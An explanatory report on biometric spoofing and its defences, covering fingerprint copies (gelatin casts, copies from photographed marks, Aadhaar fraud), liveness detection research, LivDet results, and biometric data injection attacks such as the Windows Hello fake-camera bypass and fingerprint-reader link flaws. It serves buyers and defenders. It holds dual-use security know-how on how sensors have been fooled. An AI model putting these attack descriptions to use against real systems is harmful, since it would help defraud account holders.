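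Capacitive sensors had usually rejected silicone fingers, but gelatin is electrically closer to skin. Matsumoto measured a moisture content of 23% and a resistance of 20 megohms per centimetre in gelatin fingers, compared with 16% and 16 megohms per centimetre in live ones. Silicone fingers gave no measurable value for either.

The main experiment used casts, which require the owner to cooperate by pressing a finger into a mould. The mould captures the depth of the ridges as well as their pattern. An attacker without the owner's help has to copy a mark left on a surface or a photo of one. The mark is flat and often smudged or incomplete, so the attacker must reconstruct what is missing. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) notes that the traditional forensic way of making a mark visible allows only one attempt per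 mark. Copies made without the owner's help are therefore harder to make well, but they are the more realistic threat because few victims will help make a cast.

The first fingerprint copy to attract wide public attention unlocked an iPhone 5s in September 2013. The Chaos Computer Club (2013), a German hackers' association, made the copy from a print photographed on a glass surface. In *iPhone 5S Fingerprint Sensor Fooled by German Hacker Group* (2013), Chang of ABC News reported the club's claim to have defeated the sensor within 48 hours of the phone's release. The club concluded that nobody should secure anything with a feature that people leave everywhere and cannot change. Its demonstration proved that a copy could work but did not measure how often. The club called its first method somewhat unreliable because the copied ridges were too shallow, and it switched to another.

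Criminals have since used copied fingerprints to steal money. Li and Ramachandra describe fraud against India's Aadhaar-enabled Payment System, which lets people withdraw money with a fingerprint. The thieves made artificial fingerprints from inked ones in registry documents. An inked print is usually clearer and more complete than one left on a glass, so organisations that keep such documents should restrict access to them.

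### Hardware that measures more than the ridges

Some sensors detect fake fingerprints by measuring a property that a copy of the surface pattern lacks. Different wavelengths of light penetrate skin to different depths, so a multispectral sensor can compare the surface with the tissue below. Optical coherence tomography uses light reflected at different depths to form an image of up to the top 3 mm of skin. Other devices measure pulse or blood oxygen.

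An attacker can weaken some checks for signs of life by wearing a thin artificial layer over a real finger. The finger underneath is warm and has a pulse, so the sensor must confirm that these signs come from the same tissue as the ridges. Depth imaging can reveal the extra layer, but the equipment is expensive. *Useless or used less?* notes that most systems for detecting signs of life were not commercially available and that researchers had not tested them rigorously.

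Sweat can help show that a finger is real, without an additional sensor. Moisture spreads from the pores while the finger rests on the surface, and a series of images can record the change. *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Utilizing Spatio-Temporal Features* (Husseis, Liu-Jimenez and Sanchez-Reillo, 2021) analysed changes in fingerprint videos. With the threshold set to let 5% of attacks through, the method rejected 1.11% of genuine presentations on an optical sensor and 3.89% on a thermal one. However, users have to hold still while the sensor records the video.

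### Software that classifies the image

Software can check an ordinary fingerprint image for traces of manufacture, such as bubbles, rough ridge edges or an unusual texture. Missing pores are another sign, but *Phase-PCANet for Fingerprint Image Liveness Detection* notes that pore-based methods need high-resolution images. At the common resolution of 500 dots per inch, a pixel covers 0.05 mm, so a pore 0.1 mm wide spans only two pixels.

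Other detectors cut out small patches around ridge endings and forks, classify each patch as real or fake, and combine the results. This keeps fine detail that shrinking the whole print would lose.

A detector may overlook useful evidence. Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, found that an existing network based its decisions on only part of each print. Given only the regions it had overlooked, the network classified 57% of images correctly, and 85% after retraining on such regions.

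Their own detector first measures how clear the ridges are at each point, then passes unclear regions through additional layers. It also learns to ignore ridge direction, because that direction helps identify a person but not a fake. With the threshold set to let 1% of attacks through, it rejected 42% of the genuine prints with the least distinct ridges, compared with 12% to 14% of the others. People with worn or dry fingertips may therefore be rejected far more often than the average rate suggests.

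### What the LivDet competitions found

LivDet, a competition for fingerprint PAD, has taken place every two years since 2009. The organisers run each entry on images its developers have not seen. The table shows the average errors that Micheletto and colleagues reported for the three best programs in each edition.

| Edition | Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine presentations rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
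| 2009 | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| 2011 | 27.0% | 23.5% |
| 2013 | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| 2015 | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 2017 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 2021 | 27.0% | 1.1% |

The software improved even as the tests became harder. In 2015 the organisers added some attack materials that were missing from the training data, and from 2017 all the test materials were new. Errors jumped in 2021, probably because the training data contained no glue-like materials and the test included a new method, ScreenSpoof, which copies prints from photos of marks on phone screens. Even on casts alone, the three best programs missed 17% of attacks.

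The next edition, described in *LivDet2023* (2023), added two scanners that the organisers did not identify. Entrants received genuine images from these scanners but no attacks. On average, the programs missed 14.9% of attacks on the known scanners and 39.6% on the unknown ones. One program classified every attack on one unknown scanner as genuine. The most accurate entry, from Peking University, missed 4.4% of attacks on that scanner but rejected 11.1% of genuine presentations.

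The organisers supplied no training data for the latest edition. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 3,500 genuine images and 9,260 attacks from two optical scanners, made by GreenBit and Dermalog. The Brazilian university UNIFESP and the companies Dermalog and JIIOV entered this part of the competition. The table shows the results for PAD tested without matching.

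| Detector | Scanner | Genuine rejected | Casts missed | Phone-screen copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 13.3% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| | GreenBit | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |
| Dermalog | Dermalog | 1.8% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| | GreenBit | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| JIIOV | Dermalog | 0.9% | 7.1% | 46.2% |
| | GreenBit | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

Dermalog had trained its detector partly on images from its own scanner. On that scanner, it missed only 1.2% of casts but 40% of phone-screen copies. In 2023, the most accurate entry had missed less than 1% of such copies on the same two scanner models. A good result from one edition is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle the next set of materials. The comparison does not show that the technology got worse, because both the materials and the entrants changed.

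The complete systems, which also matched the print to its owner, did not offer a good compromise either. JIIOV's system accepted 16.5% of attacks, more than twice NIST's recommended limit of 7%, and rejected 19.2% of genuine users. UNIFESP's accepted only 0.2% of attacks but rejected 99.7% of genuine users. Dermalog's accepted 50.7% of attacks. Its detector missed 98% of casts in this test, compared with 1% to 3% in the test without matching, so the submitted program may have been faulty.

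PAD itself accounts for few of JIIOV's rejections, since its detector rejected only 1.3% of genuine presentations. Most must come from matching or from how the system combines the matching and PAD scores. The same was true in 2023, when the winning detector rejected at most 0.23% of genuine presentations on the known scanners but the complete system rejected about 15%. *LivDet2023* nevertheless attributes the high rejection rates to the addition of PAD.

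Three entries are too few to represent the market, and manufacturers can use hardware that a software competition does not test. In a separate 2017 LivDet contest for complete devices, the best of nine devices missed 1.6% of attacks and rejected 1.3% of genuine presentations. It still missed 10% of attacks that used one type of artificial fingerprint.

### New materials and new sensors

Like face detectors, fingerprint detectors have trouble with unfamiliar data. A new material may leave different traces in the image, and a new sensor may change the contrast or hide the traces. Li and Ramachandra add that pressure, moisture and the habits of the person collecting the data affect the images.

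Fei and colleagues separated some of these effects using the LivDet 2021 data. Ranges cover the two directions of transfer between scanners.

| What changed after training | Average of APCER and BPCER | Genuine rejected when 1% of attacks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| Scanner, with more varied training data | 2.2–5.2% | 4.5–5.5% |
| Scanner and materials | 9.1–9.9% | 24.7–30.7% |

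In the middle row, the detector was trained on all the data from one scanner, including phone-screen copies and additional materials. The test images also differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that retraining on more varied attacks can recover much of the lost accuracy, even on an unfamiliar scanner.

Detectors have improved less since 2021 than the study suggests. The study reports an average error of 11.4% for the most accurate 2021 entry, but its figures for that entry's four test sets average 5.7%. The newer detector is better on phone-screen copies, but the older one made fewer errors on casts from both scanners.

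A detector can also reject nearly all genuine fingers when used with a new sensor. In LivDet2025, Dermalog entered a separate detector for contactless photos of fingers. It classified more than 95% of images correctly on three phone models included in its training data, but rejected 93.5% of genuine presentations on a Huawei phone that was not included. *Mobile Contactless Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection Generalizability and Explainability* describes a milder case, in which error rates rose from below 0.1% on existing databases to 4.14% on a newly captured one.

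One-class methods are meant to avoid dependence on known materials. They train only on genuine prints and reject anything that differs too much from them. An operator can adapt the detector to a new sensor without making any fakes, but it may also reject wet or scarred fingers. The 2023 competition was well suited to testing these methods because entrants had only genuine images from the unknown scanners. No entrant reported using a one-class method, so its benefit under those conditions is unknown.

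Micheletto and colleagues report that detectors perform substantially better if their training data includes genuine prints from the people they later check. A phone or door lock already has such prints from enrolment and could use them as a reference for its owner's skin.

### How small sensors raise the chance of a false match

An attacker may not need a copy of a fingerprint if the sensor records only part of the fingertip. Two people's prints are more likely to resemble each other in a small area, which contains fewer ridge endings and forks. Yu and colleagues give the size of one phone sensor as 4 by 8 mm, which would capture about a ninth of a print measuring 15 by 20 mm.

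The phone also has to recognise the finger wherever it lands, so it stores several partial images and accepts a match with any of them. If each comparison has a false match rate f, and the phone compares each of k attempts with n stored images, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^(n × k).

JIIOV's complete system had a false match rate of 0.11% in LivDet2025, with a scanner that records an area about 25 mm square. The table applies this rate to a phone that stores 12 images per finger.

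| Stored images | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| 12 (one finger) | 1.3% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| 24 (two fingers) | 2.6% | 12.4% | 23.2% |

Stored images of the same finger overlap, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the true chance of a false match is probably lower. But 0.11% may be an underestimate for partial prints. To keep that chance below 1 in 1,000 over five attempts with 24 images, the manufacturer would need a false match rate of about 1 in 120,000 per comparison. A stricter threshold achieves this but rejects the owner more often.

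Attackers can also use "master prints", patterns designed to match many people and so more likely to match than a random finger. Li and Ramachandra list these among digitally generated attacks. PAD has to stop a master print if someone turns it into a physical object, but it offers no protection against a stranger's real finger.

### Choosing a sensor, a limit and a fallback

Gelatin fingers fooled both optical and capacitive devices, so the type of sensor alone does not show how secure a product is. A buyer should ask for separate figures for casts and copies. Multispectral or depth-sensing hardware is easier to justify at an unattended door or cash machine than in a phone, and doors and cash machines also have room for a sensor that covers the whole fingertip. Staff should supervise enrolment because, as Matsumoto points out, someone could register an artificial finger and give copies to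 others.

Allowing only a few attempts helps against both fakes and false matches. If each artificial fingerprint had an independent 16.5% chance of success, the rate in JIIOV's LivDet2025 result, an attacker would have a 42% chance of getting in within three attempts and a 59% chance within five. The device should count failures across all fingers and keep the count after a restart.

Once failed fingerprint attempts reach the limit, the device should require a passcode, and only the correct passcode should reset the count. Owners need this fallback too, because the sensor may repeatedly reject worn or wet fingers. Passcode guesses need their own limit. Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one, but codes that people choose themselves are easier to guess.

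High-value actions need a second factor that the attacker cannot obtain along with the fingerprint. In the Aadhaar fraud, inked prints alone would not have been enough if a bank card or PIN had also been required. Possession of a phone is a weaker second factor than it seems, because the owner's fingerprints may be on the screen of a stolen phone. A banking app should therefore ask for a PIN before a large transfer, even if a fingerprint is enough to show the balance.

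## Stopping biometric data that never passed through the sensor

Suppose an attacker obtains a video that a bank customer recorded during an earlier identity check, and sends it to the bank's server in place of the live camera feed. The video shows a living face with natural skin and a pulse, and no trace of paper or a screen. Although the customer is not present, PAD correctly detects no artefact and the matcher correctly reports a match.

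In an injection attack, false data enters the system behind the sensor. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is designed for samples that come from the real sensor, so even a perfect PAD result is little evidence of protection against injection. The PAD testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes overall system security. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a European specification, covers attacks between the sensor and the software that extracts features from the sample.

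### Where false data can enter

An attacker can replace the camera with a program or piece of hardware that the system accepts as a real camera. An emulator, which imitates a phone on a computer, has the same effect. The attacker can also let the real camera work normally and swap its picture later, by altering software on the device or the request that goes to the server.

All of this requires some control over the device. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, therefore predicts that most attacks will come from unsupervised devices. In a remote identity check, the attacker usually owns the phone or computer. Encrypting the connection protects customers from strangers on the network, but an attacker who controls the device can still change the picture before the device encrypts it.

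Generated video makes this access more valuable. A stolen recording cannot respond to a prompt to turn left, but face-swapping software can put the victim's face on the attacker's own head as it moves. If the attacker played the video on a screen in front of the camera, PAD could look for traces of the screen. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, says that good screen detection gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

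Injection is also easier to repeat. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, presentation attacks are mostly manual, while an attacker who finds a way to inject data can do so at scale. Limiting attempts per account does not stop someone who tries a thousand accounts once each, so a service also needs to watch for many accounts using the same device or network.

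### An external camera that Windows accepted

Windows Hello lets people sign in to a computer with their face. In 2021, researchers at the security company CyberArk built a USB device that presented itself as a compatible camera and supplied stored infrared images of the computer's owner, which Windows accepted. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) explains that Windows Hello relied on the external camera even though the USB specification defines no way for a computer to verify a device's stated identity.

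Windows also ignored the colour images that came with the infrared ones. The researchers sent pictures of a cartoon character as the colour stream and still got in. Comparing the two streams would have caught this attack, but not one that used matching pictures.

The attack required possession of the computer and an infrared image of its owner, and CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) describes the fix, which restricts face sign-in to trusted cameras. People who already used face sign-in had to enter their PIN once after the update. For new users, Windows trusts the camera they enrol with.

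Users can also forbid external cameras for face sign-in while keeping them for video calls. This makes little difference on a laptop with a suitable built-in camera, but someone who relies on an external one loses face sign-in. Microsoft also says that Enhanced Sign-in Security, a feature that needs special hardware, drivers and firmware from the manufacturer, already blocked the attack where it was turned on.

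### Fingerprint readers with a weak link to the computer

In 2023, the security company Blackwing Intelligence bypassed the fingerprint readers on three laptops, from Dell, Lenovo and Microsoft. The weakness was in how the sensors communicated with the computer. The sensors read fingerprints correctly, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs*.

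These readers compare fingerprints on their own chip and send the computer only the result. This keeps the stored prints private, but a substitute device can report a match without any fingerprint. Microsoft had developed the Secure Device Connection Protocol to prevent this. It was off by default on two of the three readers, and the third used it imperfectly. In one case, a USB device took the reader's place, and the computer accepted its signal as the owner's login.

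The attacks required physical access to a computer whose owner had already set up fingerprint sign-in. Blackwing's chief executive told Dark Reading that the manufacturers had since patched their chips, but neither he nor the publication could confirm this. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Blackwing as saying that Microsoft had designed the protocol well but that manufacturers seemed to misunderstand some of its aims. The protocol also covers only a small part of what such a device does. A buyer should therefore ask whether the protocol is active on the exact model, and whether the computer rejects fingerprint readers that do not use it.

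CEN's definition of an injection attack covers only the replacement of a sample before feature extraction, so it excludes false reports of a match. A product could pass a test against CEN's specification and still be vulnerable to such reports.

### Proving where a picture came from

A sensor can authenticate its pictures with a digital signature:

1. The server sends a random number that it has never used before.
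2. The sensor takes the picture and signs it together with the number, using a secret key stored in its chip.
3. The server checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects old or repeated numbers.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a picture that the sensor signed earlier. If an app signs the picture instead of the sensor, altered software can swap the picture before it is signed, and the server receives a false image with a valid signature. Resizing or compressing the picture after signing invalidates the signature, so the server needs the original file or a trusted record of each change.

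Systems that use signed capture still need PAD, because a genuine camera pointed at a printed photo produces a correctly signed image. Few of the devices people own support signed capture. Experts cited in *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* think camera firmware could technically sign images, but they do not expect this to become mandatory soon.

Device attestation is more widely available on phones. A protected part of the phone signs a statement about its operating system and the app, and the server checks it. This makes emulators and modified phones easier to refuse, but the statement doesn't cover the image, which an attacker may still be able to swap by exploiting a flaw in an approved phone. The server also has to refuse the request when the statement is missing. Otherwise an attacker can withhold it and pass for a customer with a technical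 fault.

### Challenges and traces of manipulation

Where the operator cannot authenticate the sensor, it has to rely on weaker evidence.

| Defence | Works best against | Often misses | Honest users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random challenge | Stored recordings | Live face swapping | People with limited movement, sight or hearing |
| Detection of virtual cameras | Common camera software | Hardware substitutes, disguised software | People who use such software for video calls |
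| Detection of generated images | Fakes with visible flaws | Genuine recordings, new generators | People with poor cameras or connections |

Random movement prompts work against injected recordings for the same reason they work against replayed ones. ISO/IEC's draft gives more than a hundred possible orders as an example of enough variety to deter prepared attacks. Five movements can be arranged in 120 orders. The server should choose the order and analyse the response, because an attacker could tamper with either step if it ran on the device.

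Prompts alone do not stop a live face swap, but the draft notes that live fakes usually have more defects than prepared ones, so they are easier to detect. It suggests asking for things that are hard to synthesise, such as unusual head angles or an object moving in front of the face. The detector's advantage shrinks as live generation improves.

Some challenges require no action from the user. The server can tell the camera to change its focus and check whether the picture blurs at the right moment, or compare the phone's motion sensor readings with the movement in the video. Software that controls the phone may be able to read the same commands and falsify both the blur and the motion readings.

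Detecting generated images is different from detecting injection. In the bank example, the attacker sent a genuine video, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have found nothing. A deepfake shown on a screen in front of the camera is a presentation attack, not an injection attack. ISO/IEC is preparing a separate standard for testing deepfake detection, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*.

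### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

CEN distinguishes the injection method, which is how the false data gets in, from the instrument, which is the false sample itself. A laboratory first tries to establish a method, then uses it to deliver recordings, deepfakes and other instruments. At the "High" level, it must try at least three methods and 15 species of instrument.

A product fails if the laboratory finds one repeatable attack whose difficulty is within the level of the test, regardless of the share of attacks that succeed. ISO/IEC's draft, which builds on CEN's specification, rates difficulty by adding points for time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and other obstacles. An attack that takes a proficient person six days to develop and half a day to repeat, with public information and ordinary equipment, scores 10 points if nothing else makes it harder. That is the lowest score for "Basic";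 "High" starts at 40. In a "Substantial" test, a successful attack worth 40 points counts as a remaining risk and the product still passes.

The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, and the draft recommends a maximum BPCER of 15%. That limit is lenient, because a service that reached it would reject about one in seven honest customers.

Both documents exclude presentation attack tests and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, so a pass is not evidence that a sensor resists presentation attacks or protects its signing key well. A buyer needs separate evidence for each.

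CEN approved its specification in October 2024 for an initial three years, with a review after two years to decide whether to make it a full European standard. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists the international version, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, as a working draft whose comment period has closed. Its levels and limits may still change, and no vendor can yet claim to meet a finished ISO/IEC standard for injection.

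### Two results from one laboratory

The vendor iProov (2026) reported in February that its face verification product had passed a Level 4 evaluation by Ingenium, a British biometrics laboratory. Level 4 is Ingenium's own category, above CEN's highest level. In 40 days, the laboratory could not establish any injection method, so it never used the deepfakes and other instruments it had planned to inject. ISO/IEC's draft allows for this outcome because an instrument that cannot be injected poses no threat.

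The result is good evidence that the methods Ingenium tried are hard to use against the version it tested. Because no deepfakes reached the product, the test did not measure how well the product recognises them, so a buyer cannot tell what would happen if someone found a new way to deliver one. iProov's account does not name the methods, devices or software version, and the company provides the laboratory's report on request.

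iProov gives a BPCER of 1.3%. If the laboratory ran the minimum of 300 genuine transactions, that would be four rejections, and the 95% upper bound would be about 3%.

By contrast, Ingenium's *Evaluation statement* (2025) reports that the laboratory delivered 15 species of instrument to a rival product, FaceTec's system, at a level equivalent to CEN High, and none succeeded. This is some evidence about how the system handles false images, though the statement does not explain which defence stopped them. The test covered one version of the app on one Samsung phone, over 20 days of active testing. Neither result necessarily applies to a web page, where the operator has fewer ways to examine the device.

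### How often injection happens

No public source gives a reliable rate of injection attacks. In 2025 there was no unified system for reporting attacks on biometric systems, according to Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks*, and police forces coded recorded attacks differently. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) calls for better records of attempted attacks. It also says that most vulnerabilities reported by academics are still at the laboratory stage, but the report is about presentation attacks, so its finding is weak evidence about injection.

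CEN lists French, German and Spanish national agencies among those that have identified injection attacks as feasible. Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices for remote identity proofing* describes a 2024 report in which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, listed face presentation and injection attacks among the novel threats. These are judgements about what attackers can do and what deserves attention, and they don't measure how often attacks happen.

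The vendor iProov says that injection attacks on iOS grew by 740% in 2025, but without a starting figure this could mean a rise from 5 to 42 or from 5,000 to 42,000. Vendors see only the attacks they detect among their own customers, and a successful injection looks like a normal verification in the log. An operator can get better evidence by recording failed attestations and repeated images and comparing them with accounts that later turn out to be fraudulent.

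### A border gate and a web page on an unknown phone

At a border gate, the operator chooses the camera, installs the software and can pair the two so that the computer refuses any other camera. Locked housings and staff make the cable hard to reach. But these gates still depend on networks, and *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports expert warnings that more digital transmission could expose them to injection. The operator therefore has to authenticate every link from the camera to the matcher, including those inside its own building.

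A service that checks faces through a web page controls only its server. It cannot verify that the visitor is using a phone, because a browser on a computer can imitate one. The page has limited access to the camera's settings, and its checks run on a machine that the attacker may control. Random challenges and image analysis make an attack harder, but the server still cannot verify that the picture came from a camera.

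An app falls between these cases. It can use device attestation and gives developers access to more camera settings and motion data. According to ISO/IEC's draft, injection is harder on a phone than on a computer, since the attacker may need a modified phone and experience reverse-engineering apps. For opening a bank account or resetting a password, a service can reasonably require the app and refuse devices that fail attestation. People without a supported phone then need another route, such as visiting a branch. Attackers will also use that route if it is a web page with fewer checks.
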